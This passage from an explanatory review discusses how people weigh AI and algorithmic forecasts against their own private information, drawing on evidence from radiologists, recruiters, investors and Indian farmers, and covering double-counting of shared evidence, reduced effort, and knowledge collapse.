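The average shrinks *e* and *b* by the same proportion. She would like to remove *e* and keep *b*, since the algorithm handles A better than she does but cannot handle B. To do so, she has to start from the algorithm's forecast and add her adjustment for B, ignoring her own view of A. This gives 211 + 75 for the first product and 211 + 0 for the second.

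Participants in the mixed group behaved much as hypothesized. The weight they gave the algorithm did not differ significantly between products for which B mattered and products for which it didn't. This doesn't prove that the two weights were identical, but the right weights in the example are 0.25 and 1, and the experiment should easily have detected adjustments anywhere near that size. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that naive advice weighting increased prediction error by 20–61%.

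### When the best answer lies outside both estimates

Even choosing the perfect weight for each case would not have fixed every error, because a weighted average always falls between the two numbers being averaged. In the experiment, the best prediction lay between the participant's initial estimate and the algorithm's forecast for fewer than 55% of products, yet more than 82% of final answers did. So in more than a quarter of cases, people chose a number within that range when the best prediction was outside it.

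Suppose another participant reads A correctly but counts the effect of B as 40 units instead of 75. Her initial estimate for the first product is 251. The algorithm's forecast of 211 is lower only because it leaves out B, which she has already taken into account. If she treats the forecast as a reason to lower her estimate and goes halfway, she ends at 231. The best prediction is still 286, higher than both her initial estimate and the forecast. To reach it from 251, she would have to give the forecast a weight of about −0.9. A farmer who averages her 46% chance of rain with the AI's 60% makes the same mistake.

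Logg and colleagues recorded any weight on advice below 0 as 0, which hides this problem. If this participant had worked out the best answer and moved from 251 to 286 after seeing a forecast of 211, they would have recorded a weight of 0, as if she had ignored the forecast.

People may average because it is easy and usually safe. They need to judge the source only once, and the average of two estimates is never further from the truth than the worse one. Simple averaging was also the most common pattern in Love and colleagues' colour task, where nobody had private information. Balakrishnan and colleagues' participants may have carried over a habit that works well in ordinary life, where an adviser often knows about as much as they do.

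Another explanation is that people often cannot tell which of their facts are private. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' second experiment, telling users what inputs the algorithm uses (feature transparency) reduced prediction error by 25%. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 keeps the earlier figures and adds a third experiment, in which an intervention to stop people averaging reduced prediction error by 34%. These improvements suggest that at least part of naive advice weighting comes from how people receive a forecast, not from a fixed limit on what they can do.

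### How far the result carries

The 20–61% loss was measured in one artificial task and should not be expected to be the same on a farm or in a purchasing department. The task's features were labelled only with letters, so participants could not draw on experience. A manager who hears that her largest customer is closing down can see without a formula that the forecast is wrong, and she may well override it completely. Naive advice weighting could be weaker when it is this obvious how private information affects the forecast.

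The tendency to give every forecast the same weight could also be weaker among people who know the task well, though expertise doesn't guarantee this. The professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment relied on their own judgment more than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Relying too little on forecasts is a different mistake from giving them all the same weight, but a person can make both by giving every forecast the same low weight.

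Stakes may also matter. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) uses data from a Norwegian television game show to test the standard findings on advice, which come mostly from students playing for little or no money. Its results suggest that tightly controlled laboratory studies may not accurately show how people take advice when stakes are high and others are watching. Managers who must defend an override to their superiors face these conditions more often than online participants do.

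The experiment probably made one part of the task too easy by giving participants their private information as a labelled number, next to the other number they needed. A farmer who notices a change in the evening wind has to realise that it bears on the forecast, guess whether the model already accounts for it to avoid counting it twice, and decide how many days to adjust the forecast by.

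## How people misjudge the overlap between their evidence and the AI's

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray with an AI's help has to judge how much of the AI's evidence is new to her. Both have used the same image, so she may already have much of that evidence. She may also have read the patient's notes, which the AI never received. Agarwal and colleagues built an experiment around this situation, and the latest version of their study, from August 2026, estimates which mistakes radiologists make when they combine the AI's evidence with their own.

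### The radiology experiment

The 227 radiologists in the experiment diagnosed past patients of Stanford University's health system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They always saw the X-ray, and in different parts of the experiment they also saw an AI's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and it can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, which raises the chance of cancer. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the history was the radiologists' private information.

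The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, because most chest diseases have no definitive test. The specialists read every X-ray together with the patient's history, and a disease counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%.

Radiologists differ a good deal in skill, so comparing one group with the AI to another without it would have required a very large number of them. Each radiologist therefore worked both with and without the AI, and with and without the history. In the first of three designs, 159 radiologists each read 60 different patients, 15 for each combination. This design can measure average effects, but it cannot show how an AI prediction changes one radiologist's view of one patient. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients four times, once with each combination,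 at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it, so they could not have remembered its predictions from an earlier round.

### What the history and the AI did for accuracy

The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. With only the X-ray, radiologists gave probabilities that were on average 22.6 percentage points from the specialists' verdict, counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%. Adding the clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points, or about 4%. Adding the AI's predictions raised it by 0.3 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

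The radiologists did use the AI, moving their answers about 18% closer to its predictions. The average effect on their accuracy combined gains and losses. The AI's help made them more accurate when it gave a disease less than a 20% chance, and less accurate when it gave a chance between roughly 20% and 60%. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the disease was absent.

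Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not lose accuracy on average in any of these groups, because she could always leave her answer unchanged. She could also become more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues tested a statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with what radiologists reported without the AI. They scored it on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly ranking the sick above the healthy. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the combination 0.88, so the radiologists' reports contained some useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

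The benefit of the history depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. The specialists had read the history, so a radiologist who also reads it may agree with them more because she has the same evidence. When Agarwal and colleagues built a standard from the readings of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit disappeared. A standard that leaves out the history is unlikely to show a benefit from using it, but the benefit was also close to zero when they kept only the cases where the specialists put the probability clearly above or below 50%. The AI's advantage depends just as much on the standard. When the standard came from the participants' own readings, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of them if those readings used the history, and 48% if they didn't.

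The result that AI help did not improve accuracy much is more robust. In six alternative analyses, the average effect of AI help ranged from reducing the error by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for all 15 findings on which the AI made predictions, counting only whether each radiologist's estimate was on the correct side of 50%. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it.

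Martin also found that radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. These are only associations, but they make sense, because a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong can better judge when to rely on the AI.

### Too little weight, or the wrong direction

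Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the evidence with an equation in log odds, which turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(her own odds)

A person's own odds are those she would give without the AI. The AI's likelihood ratio measures how strongly its prediction points to the disease. The weight she gives the AI's evidence is *b* and the weight she gives her own is *d*, and both equal 1 if she combines the evidence correctly. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own (*b* < *d*) is called automation neglect, and giving it too much (*b* > *d*) is called automation bias.

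She can also wrongly use the likelihood ratio for patients in general instead of the one for patients about whom she has the same evidence. She then treats the AI's evidence as independent of hers. This error, called signal dependence neglect, can make her count the same evidence twice.

Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 0.25. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease, so her odds rise to 1, a 50% chance. The AI has detected the same shadow, along with a faint texture that she cannot see. Among patients with the shadow, the texture is half as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The AI's odds are therefore 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5, a 33% chance. The shadow is her only evidence and the AI's estimate already includes it, so she should lower her own estimate to 33%.

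But the AI's prediction of 33% is higher than the usual 20%. If she overlooks the overlap, she will treat the prediction as further evidence of disease, with a ratio of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and double her odds. Her estimate will then rise from 50% to 67%, further from both the right answer and the AI's prediction, because she has counted the shadow twice.

The next table adds the effect of underweighting, with *b* set to 0.26, the value Agarwal and colleagues estimate for radiologists. Her own odds are 1, so *d* makes no difference.

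| How she uses the AI's evidence | What she multiplies her odds by | Her final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.5 | 33% |
| With too little weight | 0.5^0.26 = 0.84 | 46% |
| Ignoring the overlap | 2 | 67% |
| With both mistakes | 2^0.26 = 1.20 | 54% |

If she gives the AI too little weight, she ends at 46%, which is still better than the 50% she started from. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI never makes its help harmful on average, as long as she gives her own evidence its full weight and allows for the overlap. She moves in the right direction but not far enough, so if the AI changes her decision, say from treating a patient to not treating him, using its evidence correctly would have changed it too. If she ignores the overlap, this guarantee no longer holds, because she may move too far or, as in the example, in the wrong direction.

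The last row shows that one mistake can partly offset the other. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more but didn't teach them to allow for shared evidence, it would move this radiologist from 54% towards 67%.

### Which mistakes the radiologists made

To estimate the equation, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what the AI's prediction added in each case. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the reports the radiologist made without the AI. This works only if those reports capture all of the overlap between the radiologist's evidence and the AI's. They then compared a version of the equation in which radiologists ignore the overlap with two in which they allow for it. The version in which they ignore it fitted the data much better. Its estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists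 gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own evidence nearly its full weight.

The data also show the pattern in the example. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although a correct combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what ignoring the overlap would do to a radiologist's answer:

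- In 22.5% of cases it would move her in the wrong direction. The AI's help increased the average error in these cases by 4.2 points.
- In 25.1% it would move her in the right direction and not too far. The AI's help reduced the error by 9.5 points.
- In the remaining 52.4% it would move her in the right direction but possibly too far. The error rose by 3.2 points.

These gains and losses nearly cancel out, which is why radiologists could respond to a good AI without becoming more accurate on average.

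The evidence for automation neglect is weaker. People use probability scales differently, so one radiologist's 5% may mean the same as another's 15%. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the radiologists' own reports to match how often the specialists found the disease, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, so the two weights were almost equal. All three versions of the equation fitted much worse after the adjustment, but the one that ignores the overlap still fitted best. Part of what looks like underweighting the AI may therefore come from how radiologists express their own confidence.

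The harm from double counting depends on how much evidence the person and the AI share. Amin and colleagues describe the net effect of AI help as the value of what the AI adds minus the loss from misusing it. Greater overlap reduces that value and, for someone who ignores the overlap, increases the loss. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when the loss outweighs the gain in a model of yes-or-no decisions. For a person who ignores overlap but gives the AI full weight, AI help can lower average accuracy only if she already has more than half of the AI's evidence and is better informed than the AI. A better-informed AI can still mislead her in particular cases, much as happened with the radiologists.

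Kong and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers' own, so the workers had little evidence to count twice. AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, even though the workers gave the models' evidence only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. In Kong and colleagues' model, AI help given that weight could do harm on average only if the overlap exceeded 86%. The data also ruled out that the workers ignored overlap completely, but could not show how much they allowed for it.

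The radiologists had much more evidence that they could count twice, because they and the AI worked from the same image. A farmer is more like them if the signs she relies on overlap heavily with the satellite data in a forecast. If she has noticed something that no instrument measures, she is closer to the online workers, and her main risk is giving the forecast too little weight.

### Why people might make these mistakes

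Before they could begin, the radiologists had to answer a set of questions correctly, including one about whether the algorithm used the clinical history as well as the X-ray. So their double counting cannot simply have come from not knowing the AI's inputs. Knowing that the AI has seen the same X-ray does not tell a radiologist how far their own impression of it should have led them to expect the AI's prediction.

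People find it hard to account for overlapping evidence even when it consists of plain numbers. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied how people form estimates from messages that partly repeat one another, as news reports often do. Suppose one source gives 10, and a second message gives 15, which is the average of that source and a new one. The new source must have given 20, so the average of the two sources is 15. Someone who averages the two messages instead gets 12.5, because she has given the first source three times the weight of the new one.

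Enke and Zimmermann measured this error on a scale where 0 means a participant corrects fully for the repetition and 1 means she ignores it. The median was 0.68 when the messages overlapped and 0.05 when they didn't. Higher stakes barely helped, with a median of 0.65. But in a simpler version of the task with overlapping messages, the median fell to 0.00. Many people can therefore correct for overlap when the calculation is easy enough. A radiologist's task is much more complex, because her impression of an image isn't a number she could subtract from the AI's prediction. A bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference to the radiologists' errors either.

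People may also underweight the AI because they tend to discount what other people have found out. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) asked people to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Each participant drew some balls, and a partner drew others from the same urn. A ball is equally informative whoever draws it, so participants should have given their partner's draws the same weight as their own. In the first experiment, with 500 people in Chennai, guesses responded 54% less to the partner's draws than to the participant's own, even though the two could discuss them and would share the payment for accuracy.

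Participants still discounted their partner's draws when the experimenter reported them exactly, so poor communication was not the reason. In the second experiment, they sat beside their partner and watched the draws, yet their guesses still responded 41% less to those draws than to their own. In the third experiment, with 4,489 people online, the gap was 17% when participants clicked a button to make their own draws. It shrank to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero, when their own draws simply appeared on the screen. Of those surveyed, 77% said they had treated the two sets of draws alike, but these people's guesses responded 15% less to their partner's draws.

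A radiologist examines the X-ray herself but only reads the AI's probability, just as a farmer digs to check her soil but only reads the forecast. If doing the work makes evidence feel weightier, both will tend to give the AI too little weight, even if they don't particularly distrust machines. However, Conlon and colleagues' participants had human partners and knew the quality of the evidence. A radiologist can reasonably doubt how good an AI is, so some of her caution may come from that doubt rather than from having examined the X-ray herself.

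### Whether people and AI should decide separately

If radiologists lose much of the benefit of AI predictions by misusing them, it may be better not to show them every prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should assign cases if it saw the AI's prediction first and could then leave the decision to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI. In their calculation, the AI is free and a radiologist costs $10 a case with or without it, since AI help saved no time (radiologists took about 4% longer with it). They inferred from the radiologists' treatment recommendations that a false alarm is typically half as bad as a missed disease.

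For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if missing them costs less than $100 a case. As that cost rises, the hospital should involve radiologists in more cases, up to 51%, but they should handle most of these without the AI. When the AI is confident, seeing its prediction improves a radiologist's answer, but the AI alone does better. When it is uncertain, radiologists do better without seeing its prediction. Dividing cases to minimise mistakes also saves $4.90 a case compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist.

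This result assumes that radiologists keep combining evidence as they did in the experiment. If they combined it correctly, few cases would go to a radiologist without the AI, because its prediction could only help. Even when a missed disease costs $10,000, the AI would decide alone the 21% of cases where a radiologist would only confirm its answer, and radiologists using the AI would decide the rest. The case for having radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on whether people can learn to use the predictions better.

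The participants had little chance to learn. They received written instructions, a short video and 50 sample X-rays with the AI's predictions, although about 60% had already used some AI tool for radiology. Repetition alone did not detectably change the AI's effect on accuracy over the four sessions of the second design.

Behaviour does change over longer periods. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This suggests that automation neglect can fade with experience, but it does not show that they had learned to allow for overlap. They may have agreed with the AI more often because they had learned when it was right, or because they had stopped checking.

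Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed separate roles for radiologists and AI in 2025, partly because of such problems. They argue that merging the work of the two can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias, according to an excerpt in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three arrangements. In the first, the AI does early work, such as preparing the clinical background from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist makes the diagnosis and the AI writes the report and suggests follow-up. The third divides the cases, so that the AI might clear normal scans by itself and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist.

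Only the third resembles the division that Agarwal and colleagues tested, and they did so by calculation from experimental data, not in a working hospital. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

The arrangements also differ in how they use private information. If an AI that reads only images clears a scan by itself, nobody considers the patient's history. This does little harm as long as the history would rarely have changed the decision, but a hospital can find that out only by sometimes checking. If the AI prepares the background, the radiologist sees a summary of the history and may never learn of a detail the AI left out. The second arrangement protects her judgement best, because she forms it from the scan and the notes before the AI adds anything.

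## How a ready forecast reduces the effort to gather local information

If the forecast on a farmer's phone is already good, she may decide that it isn't worth walking out to the field to make her own observation. She then has no private information to combine with the forecast, which is a different problem from having that information and giving it the wrong weight.

### When looking no longer pays

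Suppose that her observation, used alone to date the rains, has a noise variance of 4, so it is typically off by two days. Let *P* again be the variance that remains once she has the forecast. If she gives the observation its right weight, *P* / (*P* + 4), it reduces that variance by

*P*² / (*P* + 4)

Looking gains her 2 when the forecast leaves a variance of 4, but only 0.2 when it leaves a variance of 1. If the effort of the walk is equivalent to 0.5, she will look when she has the poorer forecast and stay at home when she has the better one.

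She stops looking once the forecast leaves a variance below about 1.7. The table includes a forecast on either side of that point.

| Variance left by the forecast | Gain from looking | Does she look? | Variance of her final estimate | Final variance plus cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.75 | 0.53 | Yes | 1.22 | 1.72 |
| 1.6 | 0.46 | No | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | No | 1 | 1 |

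When the forecast's variance falls from 1.75 to 1.6, she skips the walk and her final estimate gets worse. She is still better off, because avoiding the walk matters more to her than the lost accuracy. But someone who relies on her estimates and doesn't have to do the walking would have preferred the less accurate forecast.

A forecast that leaves a variance of 1 on average may leave a variance of 4 in some seasons. If the forecast includes an estimate of its uncertainty, a user can still make her own observations in those seasons, when doing so is worth 2. If she has stopped looking altogether, she misses the observations that would have helped most.

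Her decision can be right for her and still harm her neighbours. Suppose that ten farmers are waiting for the same rains and that, by custom, eight of them look each year and tell the others. If their errors are independent, combining the old forecast with the eight observations leaves each farmer with a variance of 0.44. The village's total loss, which is the sum of the ten variances and the effort of looking, is 8.4. When a better forecast arrives, each farmer sees that looking is no longer worth the effort, and the custom ends. Everyone now has a variance of 1, for a total loss of 10, so the better forecast has left the village worse off. The village would have done best if five farmers had kept looking, which would have reduced the loss to 6.9.

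### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less when their AI is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The last 32 applications counted towards the results. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which decisions were correct. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right in over 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

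The near-perfect AI served as a benchmark. The table compares the other groups, after adjustment for the recruiters' characteristics.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score from 1 to 10, counting confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

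Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the weaker AI seems to have increased recruiters' effort, rather than the better one reducing it. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they clicked to open sections of an application, which is the closest measure of how much information they gathered.

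The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. The weaker AI's advantage on the score that also counts confidence was on the border of statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with high-quality AI missed "some brilliant applicants" and made worse decisions than those with no AI. But Dell'Acqua gives no count of missed applicants, and both groups with an AI in the table averaged slightly above the group without one.

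Collins points out that the 85% AI would have done much better alone than with the recruiters. He also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that its AI had performed "well" with "some mistakes". This wording could have mattered more than the accuracy figures.

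The experiment also provides little evidence about local knowledge, because the applications and the algorithms came from the same survey data. The recruiters may have had almost no private information to find.

### How less effort could erode shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens over generations when one person's effort also teaches others. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements: each makes the other more valuable, and context-specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own.

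A person who makes an effort *e* learns about her own case, and AI advice supplies the same kind of knowledge. Her precision about the case, which is 1 divided by the variance, is

*Y* = *s* + *ke* + *τ*

where *s* is the precision she starts with, *k* is how much she learns from a unit of effort and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI. While working on her case, she also learns a little that is useful to everyone. Her community pools these contributions and passes them on to the next generation. If *X* is the precision of general knowledge and *E* is the community's total effort, then

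1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + *mE*) + *D*

Here *m* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and *D* is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

A person gains more from a little extra effort to gather local information when she has good general knowledge to help her interpret her case, and less when the AI's forecast already includes most of what she would find out. She ignores her contribution to general knowledge, because one person's share in a large community is negligible. So when the AI improves, people make less effort and the next generation inherits less general knowledge, which makes effort even less rewarding.

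The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge, but not to zero. If it is above 4, general knowledge settles either at a high level or at zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. As the AI improves, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. If the AI becomes more accurate than that, general knowledge always declines to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. People still receive accurate advice about their own cases, but can no longer use it.

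An elasticity of 4 is a strong reaction. It means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

Welfare is highest at an intermediate accuracy, even when the elasticity is too low for a tipping point. As AI advice nears perfection, further improvements help less, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. When collapse is possible, the best accuracy is below the threshold, though not necessarily far below. For very large communities, the paper's formula puts it at 80% or more of the threshold, with accuracy measured as precision. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider adding noise to AI advice to keep it at the best accuracy, after a temporary ban if general knowledge has fallen too low.

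### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

The paper is purely theoretical, and its most dramatic result depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect the elasticity to vary widely between fields. Licensing, liability and reputation force doctors and engineers to keep learning, whatever an AI can tell them. The MIT Stone Center, which published the model, likewise expects AI to erode but not eliminate collective knowledge where training is mandatory.

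The best evidence Kallel and El Louadi found for this mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company documents.

Their objection that AI can itself produce general knowledge seems stronger. The basic model rules this out, yet AlphaFold has predicted the structures of many proteins, and AI systems now prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI produces a fixed flow of general knowledge. General knowledge can't fall to zero in this version, but more accurate advice still leaves people with less of it than they would otherwise have. It could increase, though, if AI's discoveries grow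 quickly enough as its advice improves.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike. Real communities include experienced people who maintain and pass on knowledge as their main work, not to solve a case of their own. Adding them to the model, much like adding a fixed flow of AI discoveries, keeps knowledge from falling to zero but doesn't stop everyone else from contributing less.

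People may also resume learning after the AI gives them a wrong answer. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of a population that can learn from an AI that tracks the population's own average. In the simulation, easy copying brings the population no lasting benefit unless people relearn for themselves when a copied answer fails. A farmer whose seedlings die after bad advice has an obvious reason to start checking the soil again, as long as somebody still knows what to look for.

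The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge is also false for some decisions. A farmer can follow an instruction to sow on Tuesday without understanding why, although she will be less able to notice when it is wrong.

The proposal to limit accuracy has attracted little enthusiasm. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company has a reason to make its product worse, and that governments would struggle to agree on a limit and enforce it. They prefer the paper's other remedy, better ways of pooling what people learn, which always raises welfare in the basic model. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer accepts the mechanism but thinks the model understates the danger, because the financial system rewards private predictions much more than checking and sharing knowledge.

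### Private information in financial markets

Similar effects may appear in markets, where investors gather private information for profit. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, gives the example of an investor who visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders. If an AI can already infer the company's sales from published reports, this clue changes the investor's forecast less. A better forecast also makes investors more certain and so more willing to trade, which increases their response to the clue. But Shimao proves that, under certain assumptions about how investors forecast, the overall response falls when the better AI first arrives.

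Prices then reveal less of what investors have learned privately. In Shimao's numerical example, the precision of this new information in prices fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI entered the market. It fell further to 2.07 after investors retrained their algorithms on the changed prices, a total decline of about 16%.

The same trades also pass on the AI's analysis to people who could not have done it themselves. In another calculation, the spread of advanced AI increased what a less capable observer could learn from prices by about 36%, but it reduced the information in prices that the best analysis of public data could not provide by about 13%.

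The study had no human participants, and its evidence on private clues comes from a model, simulated markets and a test of two language models. In the test, both language models received the same financial data and a hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. The newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, moved its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did. The investors in Shimao's model receive their clues free, so the study shows them using private information less, not searching for it less. Responding less can be correct when public analysis has improved, but an investor who has to pay for the trip to the supplier may then decide not to go.

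Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, analyzed 54,879 quarterly observations of individual stocks. An increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices by 9% to 13%, up to a month before scheduled company announcements. The algorithms are programs that place orders, and most did not offer anyone a better forecast. A likely explanation for the drop is that fast programs detect the orders of investors who have done research and trade ahead of them, which makes the research less profitable. The result therefore supports the idea that people gather less information when it earns them less, but not the claim that good forecasts cause this. Weller also measured the information in prices, not the research itself.

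Society may lose little if investors stop looking for figures that a company will publish in a few weeks. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) draws on an old argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that trading early on such information is profitable but has little social value. Information about a farmer's soil is different because nobody will publish it if she doesn't check the soil herself.

### Paying people to think for themselves

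If people gather too little local information because the effort falls on them, someone could pay them to gather more. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested such a payment in *When Thinking Pays Off*. Accepting an AI's answer takes less effort than working out one's own. Suppose that a correct answer earns 6 pence, that a person would be right 80% of the time if she tried, and that the effort of trying feels to her like losing 1 penny. She will then accept the answer of any AI that is right more than 63% of the time, even if she would be right more often herself. A bonus of 1.25 pence for each correct answer she works out herself would make up for the effort.

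In the experiment, 180 online participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, with a 6 pence bonus available only when the AI was unsure.

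| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but accuracy barely changed. The differences in overall accuracy were about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people, which would normally be far too small to distinguish from chance, although Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant. The gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but still uncertain for groups of this size. Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported more mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images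 completed suggests that they gave about 15 correct answers in the five minutes, compared with about 16 for the group with no bonus.

The bonus on every image also gave people an incentive to choose to classify an image themselves and then copy the AI's answer. The rate at which participants chose to classify an image and matched the AI's answer rose from 17% without a bonus to 45% with it. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but several participants said they had copied the AI for the money.

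If a village paid farmers a flat fee for reporting when they expected the rains, a farmer could collect it by copying the date from her phone. *The Market Is the Reward* proposes paying for what a piece of evidence adds, taking into account its cost and whether others have already supplied it. A copied forecast would then earn nothing, and neither would the tenth report that the sky is clear.

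## What farmers do with weather forecasts and their own signs of rain

Farmers have their own reason to think about when the rains will come, because their harvests depend on it. A farmer who sows after the first showers may lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, but if she waits until she is certain, she gives up part of the growing season. In recent years, economists have given forecasts to thousands of Indian farmers and measured how their beliefs, planting and trust changed.

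### A monsoon forecast in 250 villages

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Telangana, a state in southern India that gets about 80% of its rain in the summer monsoon. The researchers chose 250 villages with little irrigation and interviewed about five farmers in each. In 100 villages picked at random, they offered farmers a forecast, about 40 days ahead, of when the monsoon would begin. In another 50 they offered insurance against late rains, and in the last 100 they offered nothing. The forecast came from a statistical model, not from AI, but farmers had to decide how far to trust it, much as they would with an AI forecast.

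To record when farmers expected the monsoon, the researchers gave each one ten beans to spread over the periods of the local farming calendar, which last about two weeks each. Farmers first placed one bean for each of the past ten years in the period when the monsoon had arrived. They then moved the beans to show when they expected it that year. About two weeks after hearing the forecast, they did the task again.

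Before the forecast, some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others did. Afterwards, the average error in farmers' expected dates was 26% smaller in villages offered the forecast than in villages not offered it (about seven days instead of ten).

Because the forecast was right, farmers who moved towards the actual date also moved towards the forecast. If every farmer had moved by the same proportion, the result would correspond to a weight on advice of 0.26, or about 0.3 among the 85% or so who accepted the forecast. That is close to the usual figure in laboratory experiments, but the estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with any reduction in error from about 2% to 49%.

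Most farmers probably shifted their expectations too little towards the forecast. The researchers told them that it had been within a week of the true start of the rains in 37 of the past 50 years, which implies a typical error of about six days if the errors follow a normal curve. The start of the rains typically varies from year to year by about 20 days in Telangana, or by about ten within an average district in India's monsoon region. A farmer who knew only the usual date should therefore have moved between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the way to the forecast. A weight of 0.3 on the forecast would have been right for a farmer whose own estimate was typically off by only four days. Few farmers can have been that accurate, because neighbours' expectations were weeks apart.

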